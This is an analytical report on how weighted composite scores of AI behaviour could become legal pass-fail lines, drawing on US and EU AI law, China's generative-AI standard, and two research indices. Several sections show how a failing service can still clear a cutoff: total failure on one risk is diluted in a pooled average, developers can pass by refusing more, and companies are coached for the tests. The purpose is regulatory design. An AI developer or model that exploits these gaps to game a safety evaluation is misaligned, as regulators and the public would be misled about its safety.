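# Turning weighted composite indices into legal pass-fail lines for AI systems

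## What a composite pass-fail line is and what AI law now requires

A composite pass-fail line is a legal rule that permits or forbids an AI system based on a single number. A regulator tests the system on several behaviours, such as honesty and the protection of private data, combines the results by a fixed formula, and compares the total with a value set in the rule. Lenders, environmental agencies and health authorities have used combined scores for decades. As of December 2026, the main American and European AI laws and bills contain parts of such a rule, but none appears to contain all of it.

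### The parts of the rule

The rule starts from sub-scores, each of which is a system's measured result on one behaviour, such as the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Sub-scores rarely have the same units. One test may produce a percentage of prompts, and another a count of leaked phone numbers per thousand conversations, where lower is better. The regulator therefore converts every result to a common scale, a step called normalisation. Many indices use a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is best.

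Weights come next. Each weight is a fraction that fixes how much its sub-score counts, and together the weights add up to one. A formula then turns the sub-scores and weights into the composite index. The simplest formula is the weighted average, which multiplies each sub-score *s* by its weight *w* and adds the products:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A regulator could choose a different formula, such as the geometric mean. It multiplies the scores together, so one very low score sharply lowers the index.

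The rule may also contain floors, which are minimums that individual sub-scores must reach regardless of the index. The cutoff is the value of the index at which the verdict changes from fail to pass. The last part is the legal consequence, which might be a ban on release, a licence, a fine, or a presumption that the developer can try to rebut.

Suppose a rule covers four behaviours, uses a weighted average, has no floors and sets the cutoff at 75. Two systems take the tests:

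| Behaviour | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.4 | 76 | 95 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 76 | 90 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 76 | 40 |
| Equal treatment | 0.1 | 76 | 30 |
| **Index** | | **76** | **76** |

System B's index is 38 + 27 + 8 + 3 = 76, the same as System A's, so both systems pass. System B passes through compensation, meaning that its high scores on refusal and honesty make up for its low scores on privacy and equal treatment. Whether that is a fault depends on what the legislator wanted. Someone worried mainly about help with weapons might prefer System B, because it is far better than System A at refusing dangerous requests. Someone who regards privacy and equal treatment as rights will think System B should have failed. A floor of 50 on every behaviour would fail System B but still pass System A. A conjunctive rule, which drops the index and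 requires a system to pass each behaviour separately, would do the same if the pass mark for each were 75.

### Informing the public and deciding a legal right

The same arithmetic can produce a published ranking. Readers can look up the sub-scores, disagree with the weights and ignore the total. A business that handles medical records could see that System B scored 40 on privacy and buy System A, regardless of their totals.

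Once the index determines whether a developer may sell the system, that second look no longer changes the outcome. A system scoring 74.9 stays off the market and one scoring 75.1 can be sold, though hardly any user could tell them apart. The choice between a privacy weight of 0.2 and one of 0.3, a matter of editorial taste in a ranking, now determines who may sell, and a developer whose system fails can ask a court to review that choice.

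A third use, common in AI law, falls between these two. The law sets a numerical threshold to determine which developers have duties. Crossing it brings a developer under the law but does not determine whether its model is acceptable.

### Why legislators want one number, and why critics distrust it

The main appeal of a composite pass-fail line is clarity. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue in *Beyond FLOPs* that regulatory criteria must be clear, and that a qualitative test with many parts would create uncertainty and discourage innovation. A single number also lets a regulator compare products that have little else in common. And because the law sets only the total score, developers can choose which behaviours to work on to comply.

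Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn nonetheless criticise training compute, the measure that AI law mostly uses, which counts the floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. They argue that any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because better training methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. They also expect developers to respond to the threshold, for example by halting training just below it and releasing a model with more errors than further training would have left. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a related reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, saying that small specialised models could be as risky as the large ones it covered.

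This criticism applies only partly to a behavioural index. Honesty and privacy scores measure conduct that the law is meant to regulate, whereas compute is an input to training, so an index should misclassify fewer systems if its tests are sound. Developers still have an incentive to do just enough to pass. An index also has a weakness that a compute count lacks, because its total conceals which behaviour is poor.

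The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the central requirements of a blueprint for a federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A composite line would need an accepted test for every behaviour in its formula before anyone could calculate the total.

### State law

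California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can, which is also an argument against writing a test formula into a statute.

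California's AI law, *SB 53*, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing their approach to safety, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but its backers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the result as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The law does not set a score that a model must reach.

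New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and duties, with the one large exception that Illinois requires outside audits of large developers. New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

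The Illinois audit produces something like a verdict, because the auditor determines whether a company has followed its own framework. But a company with a strict framework faces a harder test than one with a lax framework, so the results cannot show whose model is safer. Technology trade groups opposed the audit as premature, citing the lack of certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards. The NYU centre calls that argument weak. The argument would be stronger against a composite line, because an index that applies to every developer requires an industry-wide standard, which an audit against a company's own framework does not.

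Other states are moving in the same direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The Massachusetts proposal goes furthest on testing. The amendment text in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers to hire independent evaluators at least every 120 days to assess their models for each category of catastrophic risk. Developers would also publish a risk report, renewed at least every 180 days, that gives the level of each type of risk remaining after safeguards, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Evaluators would assess each risk separately and explain their reasoning in prose. The text has no formula for combining the risks and no level at which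 a model fails.

The "rating system" in the amendment applies only to the evaluators. The attorney general could publish ratings based on the rigour of their analysis, their record of finding real problems and feedback from others in the field. These ratings would inform people who buy evaluations, but the amendment does not take away any right from an evaluator with a low rating.

None of this is law yet. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Senate passed its AI provisions in July as part of an economic development bill, while the House version has none. A conference committee has had the bill since 30 July. The bill will die if the two chambers do not agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

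### The federal proposals

No federal statute requires a frontier model to pass a safety test. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations urged the Senate to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The letter does not specify what form these standards should take, and a composite pass-fail line could be one.

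*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Under this licensing system, each such model would be either approved or rejected.

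The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold models to government safety standards. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Enforcing such a bound would require an agreed measure of capability, and building one would involve many of the same decisions about scales and weights as building a behavioural index. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

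Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The earlier July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. Under this test, a large enough benefit can compensate for a given risk, but the text does not convert the two to a common scale.

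The July text would have federally licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, do the measuring. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The department would revoke an organisation's licence if models the organisation had verified fell short, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it. Fathom, which supports independent verification, praised the bill because it does not fix one testing method in statute.

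### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A provider has to meet all of them, so excellent documentation does not make up for poor oversight. This is a conjunctive rule in form, though most of its standards are descriptions rather than scores. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the European system relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, whereas a federal draft in the United States would require an independent assessor.

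The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's developer then takes on further duties. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk. *Recital 111* treats compute as one approximation of capability and calls for regulators to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on an "overall assessment" of criteria that include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This is the closest the Act comes to a composite index, because officials combine several dimensions into one decision. But the recital sets no weights or cutoff, and designation gives the developer more duties without taking its model off the market.

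### Whether any law or bill sets a weighted behavioural index

The three state statutes, the Massachusetts amendment, the July FRONTIER text and the European recital contain no formula that weights several behaviours and ties a legal verdict to the total. Hashim and colleagues mention no such formula in their comparison of the federal proposals. A statute in another country or a rule for a single industry might contain one. China's standard for generative AI services comes closer than the texts above because it sets minimum pass rates, but it applies them to separate tests.

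AI law does contain numerical thresholds that determine what is legal. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that the US Treasury's rule on investment in China, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits certain deals if the AI system involved took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. However, these thresholds measure compute, and the rule restricts investment rather than the model's behaviour.

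A composite line could also take effect without a legislature writing one. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the safety standards after enactment, and it might choose an index. Under the July FRONTIER text, a verification organisation could propose a weighted index with a cutoff as its method and obtain a licence to use it. A competitor could obtain a licence for different weights. If the first organisation used the weights in the example above and the second weighted all four behaviours equally, System B would score 76 with the first and 63.75 with the second, so its developer would have good reason to hire the first.

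## How AI tests already turn many scores into one verdict

Several AI tests already combine many results into a single score or grade. China's national standard for generative AI services pools 31 kinds of harmful output into one pass rate. The Cross-Compliance Index, a research proposal from South Korea, has explicit weights and a pass line. The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from the group EuroSafeAI, grades models from F− to A+, but its grades have no legal effect.

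### China's standard and its legal standing

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Its central rule is that at least 90% of a service's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks (*Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Eight of these are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 range from leaking trade secrets and invading privacy to giving grossly inaccurate answers in a medical service.

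An output fails if it contains any of the risks, and all failures count equally, so an answer that promotes terrorism lowers the pass rate as much as one that disparages an occupation.

The T in the standard's number marks it as a recommended standard. Under the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)* (2017), firms must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. GB/T 45654-2025 gets its practical force from a binding regulation, the Interim Measures of July 2023. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, and the standard supports this filing, according to its introduction. Providers now file their algorithm with the central internet regulator and their generative service with its provincial office, according to a guide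 by the law firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*). According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration.

Filing works much like licensing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by Bit Wise for the ChinaTalk newsletter, describes the process based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Companies submit their test questions and other documents, and give the regulator accounts for trying the model before launch. If the regulator is dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said that a company can't really "fail" but can be stuck in this loop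 for a long time.

A score of 90% does not guarantee approval. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an article on the standard's 2024 draft, Bit Wise called compliance necessary in practice but not sufficient, because the authorities run their own tests. The article also cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, which reported that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard does. Developers run the standard's tests themselves or choose a third party to do so. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

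The 90% minimum is in the main text of the standard. The number of test questions, the sampling method and several other pass marks are in an annex headed "for reference", which leaves assessors some room to use other methods.

### How question counts act as weights

The standard lists no weights, but the developer's question bank supplies them. Under the annex, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. If *n* is the number of questions on a risk, *N* the size of the bank and *p* the share of safe answers on that risk, then the pass rate across the bank is

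pass rate = (n₁/N)p₁ + (n₂/N)p₂ + … + (n₃₁/N)p₃₁

This is a weighted average in which each risk's weight is its share of the questions. In a bank of the minimum size, the annex fixes the place of 1,130 questions and leaves 870 to the developer:

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 | 20% |
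| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5% |
| Other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or useless content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2% |
| Developer's choice | – | – | 870 | 43.5% |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and check the answers by hand. They then draw at least 1,000 for a technical check with keywords and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The service must reach 90% on each check, but no minimum applies to any single risk.

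Suppose a service gives a prohibited answer to all 50 questions about promoting terrorism and a safe answer to everything else. About 25 of those questions would appear in a sample of 1,000, so the service would score about 97.5%. Even if all 50 happened to be in the sample, it would score 95% and pass. If 5% of its answers to the other questions were also unsafe, its expected score would still be a passing 92.6%.

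A service can also fail a whole group of risks and still pass. The seven risks concerning other people's rights include defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to physical or mental health. With the minimum number of questions, a service that failed every question on these seven risks and no others would score about 93%. One that failed every question on core socialist values would score at most 80%. The question counts therefore give political content much more weight than privacy, although the 90% rule does not distinguish between them.

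Failing one dimension completely lowers a weighted average by at most that dimension's weight. A system that is perfect on everything else therefore still passes if that weight is no larger than the gap between a perfect score and the cutoff. Here the gap is ten percentage points, four times the minimum weight of the terrorism questions.

Developers can change these weights. A developer that assigned all 870 free questions to other people's rights would raise that group's share from 7% to 50.5%. Such choices can affect how models compare. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested Chinese and foreign models on 2,303 questions in six categories. The Chinese models generally complied more, but the gap narrowed on commercial questions. A test with many commercial questions would therefore make foreign models look closer to Chinese ones than a test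 with few.

A larger question bank weakens the per-risk minimums further, because they are counts, not percentages. NetEase recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report as saying that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000. Fifty questions on terrorism would have a weight of only 0.25% in a bank of 20,000, and the annex would assign fewer than 6% of the questions to particular risks. A regulator that wanted stable weights would have to set the minimums as percentages.

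### Refusal tests and training data

Under the annex, assessors also test whether a service refuses the right questions. They use two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the service should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

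The first refusal test is stricter than the 90% rule, but it can also miss total failure on one risk. If 20 questions in a 500-question bank cover that risk, a service that answered all 20 and refused everything else would refuse 96% of the bank. The test samples 300 questions and allows up to 15 answers, so the service would pass in about 19 draws out of 20. A service that failed completely on two such risks would refuse 92% of the bank and almost always fail the test.

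The second refusal test prevents a service from passing by refusing every question, which would produce no harmful content. A service must meet every expected result in this part of the annex, so high safety scores cannot make up for excessive refusal. The full design is therefore a conjunctive rule made of pooled averages. Strong results on some of the 31 risks can offset weak results on others within a test, but not across tests.

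Training data have their own pass marks. The main text bars a developer from using any source in which more than 5% of sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", and requires the developer to filter the rest. To check the filtering, the annex requires assessors to manually review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Assessors must also check at least 10% of the data with keywords and classifiers, with a pass mark of 98%. This mark may be higher because automated tools miss some violations that a human would catch. Good results on training data cannot make up for unsafe outputs, or the reverse.

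All these tests use questions that the developer can prepare for. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft standard did not require "red teaming", in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a small industry now coaches companies for the tests.

### The Cross-Compliance Index

Min, Lee and Kwak (2026), in *Cross-Assessment & Verification for Evaluation (CAVe) Framework*, proposed an index much closer to the composite line a legislator might write. They looked for measurable requirements common to the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and two international standards from ISO and IEC, and settled on accuracy, robustness, privacy and fairness. They left out transparency and human oversight, among other things, because regulators mostly express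 these as procedures that are hard to score.

The calculation has five steps, which the privacy score from their hospital example can illustrate:

1. Normalisation puts each raw measurement *m* on a scale from 0 to 1, using a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U*. The formula is (m − L)/(U − L), or one minus that amount if a lower measurement is safer. The hospital system's privacy score is 0.75.
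2. A threshold interval sets the range in which improvement earns credit. Scores at or below the lower threshold become 0, scores at or above the upper threshold become 1, and those in between rise in a straight line. With an interval from 0.6 to 1, a score of 0.75 becomes (0.75 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.375.
3. An evidence penalty takes off a fraction for missing or unverifiable documentation. A penalty of 20% reduces 0.375 to 0.30.
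4. A weighted average of the four results gives a score for each legal framework. All four weights are 0.25 in the published tests, so privacy adds 0.075 to the EU score.
5. A second weighted average combines the three framework scores into the index. The hospital example gives the EU framework a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each.

In the tests, a system passes with an index of at least 0.80, fails below 0.60, and is graded "Conditional" in between. A veto can fail a system for a specific fault, such as a major privacy breach, whatever its index. A separate worked illustration in the paper sets the two lines at 0.70 and 0.50 instead, so a system with an index of 0.73 would pass there but be graded Conditional in the tests.

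The first test case is a simple spam filter, which the researchers trained on a public collection of text messages and tested on 1,672 others. It classified 98.5% of them correctly and did almost as well after the researchers corrupted a tenth of the characters. With equal weights for the three frameworks and a 20% evidence penalty on EU privacy, its index was 0.9741, a clear pass. Its fairness score of 0.9908 comes from comparing the rates of false alarms on short and long messages, so it does not show whether the filter treats groups of people equally.

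The second case is a system that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays. Min and colleagues took the inputs for its index from earlier research instead of testing one system on all four measures. Accuracy was 0.768, robustness 0.7974, privacy 0.75 and fairness 0.907. The index was 0.5046, so the system failed.

The two published totals use different threshold intervals. The text contradicts itself about which interval applied, but the inputs settle the matter: 0.9741 results only from an interval of 0 to 1, and 0.5046 only from 0.6 to 1. Applying each interval to both systems gives these results:

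| Threshold interval | Spam filter | X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.974 (Pass) | 0.787 (Conditional) |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.960 (Pass) | 0.505 (Fail) |

The spam filter passes either way. The X-ray system's index falls by 28 points on a 100-point scale, even though the system, its weights and the pass line stay the same. A developer challenging a real verdict would ask why 0.6 was the right lower threshold, and a regulator would need an answer based on the harm such scores represent.

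A veto would still fail the X-ray system under both intervals. Min and colleagues suggest rejecting any diagnostic system with an error rate above 10%, and they calculate this one's rate as 1 − 0.768 = 23.2%. But 0.768 is the system's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Subtracting that from one does not give the share of wrong diagnoses, so a veto on error rates would need a different measurement.

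The framework weights have little effect on the index. Min and colleagues report that the X-ray system's index declines as the EU weight rises, which they attribute to the greater emphasis on privacy. But privacy has a weight of 0.25 in every framework, so the frameworks in the published setup differ only in the evidence penalty on EU privacy. With the 0.6 to 1 interval, raising the EU weight from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the index only from 0.512 to 0.497. A legislature could therefore change these weights substantially and hardly affect a verdict. The threshold interval has a much larger effect, although it looks like a technical setting.

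The index is better than the Chinese pass rate at keeping a system from passing when it fails one dimension completely. Its four dimensions have equal weight, so a system that scores zero on one can reach at most 0.75, which is below the 0.80 needed to pass. It could still be graded Conditional. This protection depends on having few dimensions. With ten equally weighted dimensions, a system could score zero on one and still pass with 0.90.

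### EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index covers more behaviours and has been used to test actual frontier models. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built it in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* from 1,188 items in 19 public benchmarks (standard test sets). They sorted the benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They then tested 18 models.

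The researchers first give each model an item in its published form, but they don't count this result because the model may have seen the item in training. They then vary the item in four ways, by paraphrasing it, switching its tone between formal and casual, framing the request differently, or asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they place the request in a simulated workplace, with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), background documents and some pressure to complete the task.

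The dashboard can combine these results in two ways. The average view takes the mean of the score on the four alterations and the score on the workplace scenario, so the single scenario counts as much as the four alterations together. The worst-case view keeps only a model's lowest score on each item and averages those. All 18 models score lower in the worst-case view, by between 14.76 and 36.59 points on a scale of 100. Five of them show the range:

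| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.70 | 65.35 | 18.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.81 | 16.22 | 28.59 |

Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have almost the same average score, but Gemma's worst-case score is more than 14 points higher. Both would pass a legal cutoff of 70 on the average, but only Gemma would pass a cutoff of 45 on the worst case.

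Whether the lowest score or the average is the better choice depends on the harm. Someone seeking help with a weapon can reword a request until one version works, so the lowest score better reflects the danger. The average better describes what happens to people who ask once and accept the answer.

Part of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model behaved safely 90% of the time in each of the five conditions, and its lapses fell at random. Its average would be 90, but it would behave safely in all five conditions on only 59% of items (0.9⁵). With ten conditions, the figure would be 35%. A worst-case cutoff therefore means little unless the rule also fixes how many versions of each question the tester may try.

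Some altered questions also test something different from the originals. A blind human rater compared 96 altered items with their originals and judged that 83% tested the same harm, though only 67% of the manipulation items did. If an alteration makes a request harder to handle safely, the worst-case result will tend to come from that version. The grading looks sounder. Two AI models scored most of the answers, and on a sample of about 95 they agreed with human graders nearly as often as the humans agreed with each other.

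### The weights inside the European index

The scores on the dashboard fit a simple average of the four risks, where each risk's score is a simple average of its benchmarks. Only one benchmark counts towards loss of control, so it determines a quarter of the total. It consists of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power and whether it would side with other AI systems against the people running it. Harmful manipulation has eleven benchmark rows, each worth about 2.3% of the total. Adding a twelfth would reduce the weight of the other eleven, even if nobody thought them less important. The risk as a whole would still count for a quarter, unlike in the Chinese standard, where a risk with more questions gets more weight. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk.

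The dashboard also lets users count a model's capability against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a measure of general capability from 0 to 100 and *w* the weight that the user chooses, then the displayed score is

score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ

The index is a weighted geometric mean of a model's safety score and 100 minus its capability score, where *w* is the weight on the second term. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if *w* is zero, but about 57 if *w* is one half. A law would have to fix *w*, which would determine how much safer a more capable model must be to pass.

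Excessive refusal does not affect the overall score. The researchers report results from a benchmark of legitimate security questions but leave them out of the score because the benchmark does not measure the risk of cyberattacks. In the worst-case view, Anthropic has the highest overall score (73.5) but the lowest on the legitimate questions (54.6), while Mistral has the lowest overall score (17.9) but the highest on those questions (98.8). If a cutoff used the overall score alone, developers could pass by making their models refuse more. The Chinese standard's second refusal test is designed to prevent this.

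Emmerson and colleagues do not offer the index as a test of legal compliance, and they say it should not be used to certify any model or company as safe. They asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and answer a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one overall score is not enough to call an organisation safe.

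## Putting sub-scores on one scale and setting their weights

A weight has no fixed meaning until the regulator has chosen a scale for the sub-score it multiplies. In the Cross-Compliance Index, changing the scaling interval moved the X-ray system from "Conditional" to "Fail" without any change to the weights. Scales and weights jointly determine how far a better score on one behaviour can offset a worse score on another, so a regulator has to set them together.

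### Three common scales

The usual method is min-max normalisation, the first step of the Cross-Compliance Index. On a scale from 0 to 100, with end points *W* (worst) and *B* (best), a measurement *m* earns

score = 100 × (m − W)/(B − W)

If lower measurements are better, *W* is larger than *B*. The regulator can fix the end points in advance or use the worst and best results among the systems tested.

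A standard score, or z-score, expresses how far a system is from the average:

z = (m − mean)/standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the results spread around their mean. If lower is better, the regulator reverses the sign.

A percentile rank ignores the size of the differences and counts how many of the other systems a system beats:

rank = 100 × (systems beaten)/(systems tested − 1)

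Suppose a privacy test counts leaked phone numbers per thousand conversations, and five systems take it:

| System | Leaks | Fixed end points (50 and 0) | Observed end points (30 and 2) | Standard score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 96 | 100 | +0.78 | 100 |
| Q | 4 | 92 | 93 | +0.59 | 75 |
| R | 6 | 88 | 86 | +0.39 | 50 |
| S | 8 | 84 | 79 | +0.20 | 25 |
| T | 30 | 40 | 0 | −1.96 | 0 |

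With fixed end points of 50 and 0, preventing one leak raises the score by 2 points. With the observed end points, it raises the score by about 3.6. With percentile ranks, a difference of two leaks between P and Q changes the score by 25 points, as does a difference of 22 leaks between S and T.

These differences affect the index. If privacy has a weight of 0.2, one fewer leak adds 0.4 to the index under the fixed end points. If refusing dangerous requests has a weight of 0.4 and its score is simply a percentage, one more percentage point of refusals also adds 0.4. The rule therefore treats one leak as equal to one percentage point of refusals. Moving the privacy scale's worst value from 50 leaks to 100 would halve the effect of each leak on the index, just as cutting the privacy weight to 0.1 would. It would also raise privacy scores, so more systems would clear an unchanged cutoff.

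A straight-line scale may suit rare harms poorly. If 50 leaks score 0 points and no leaks score 100, cutting leaks from 2 to 1 earns the same 2 points as cutting them from 30 to 29, although the first change halves the risk. Taking logarithms before normalising gives equal credit for equal proportional reductions. If 100 leaks score 0 points and 0.1 leaks score 100, every tenfold reduction is worth 33.3 points. Which scale is fairer depends on whether the regulator cares about the number of people harmed or the effort that each further improvement takes.

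### Why relative scales make a verdict depend on competitors

Suppose systems S and T leave the market and two new systems arrive with 1 and 3 leaks. System R still has 6 leaks, but it is now last, so its percentile rank falls from 50 to 0. With a privacy weight of 0.2, its index falls by 10 points. If R's index was 80 and the cutoff is 75, its index is now 70 and it becomes illegal because its competitors improved.

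Standard scores have the same problem. R's score falls from +0.39 to −1.63 because both the mean and the standard deviation have changed. Observed end points can be even less stable. If only T withdrew, S would become the worst system tested, and its score would fall from 79 to 0.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) notes that ranking is unaffected by outliers but discards information about absolute performance. That loss may not matter in a league table, whose purpose is comparison, but a safety law must take into account how much harm a system does. If every system were dangerous, the best of them would still get a perfect rank, and a developer could improve its own rank by entering several poor models.

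A regulator can solve this by fixing the end points in the rule. It can also use standard scores if it freezes the mean and standard deviation at a reference year's values. The standard score is then also linear, so each leak changes it by the same amount, and a developer can calculate before release whether its system passes. The regulator still has to justify the numbers it fixes, preferably by showing how much harm occurs at each end of the scale.

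### How a weight of one half can decide almost nothing

A sub-score's nominal weight is the number in the formula that sets how much the index changes when that sub-score rises by a point and the others stay the same. Which sub-score separates the systems that pass from those that fail depends on both the weights and how widely the scores vary.

In the following example, refusal and honesty each have a weight of 0.5 and the cutoff is 80:

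| System | Refusal | Honesty | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 50 | 71 | Fail |
| 2 | 90 | 58 | 74 | Fail |
| 3 | 88 | 66 | 77 | Fail |
| 4 | 88 | 74 | 81 | Pass |
| 5 | 90 | 82 | 86 | Pass |
| 6 | 92 | 90 | 91 | Pass |

Honesty scores alone determine all six verdicts, which would stay the same if every system scored 90 on refusal. All the refusal scores lie between 88 and 92, so a system with an honesty score above 72 passes and one below 68 fails. Refusal can affect the verdict only when honesty is between 68 and 72, and no system here is in that range.

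The effective weight captures this difference. One common definition is

effective weight = w × cov(s, index)/var(index)

where *w* is the nominal weight and *s* the sub-score. The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance, cov, measures how far two quantities move together. The effective weights add up to one. In the example, honesty has an effective weight of 98.6% and refusal 1.4%.

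Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, prefer a related measure they call the main effect. It is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if one sub-score were the same for every system. Unlike the effective weight, it can't be negative, and it also captures nonlinear relationships.

They illustrate the problem with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, the dean has in practice created a publications index, because publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the total and the other two for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

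Standardising the sub-scores so that all have the same spread can magnify differences that hardly matter. In the six-system example, it would make one point of refusal worth about 8.4 points of honesty. System 1 would then rank above System 4 because its 4-point lead on refusal would outweigh its 24-point deficit on honesty, even if 88% and 92% are both acceptable refusal rates.

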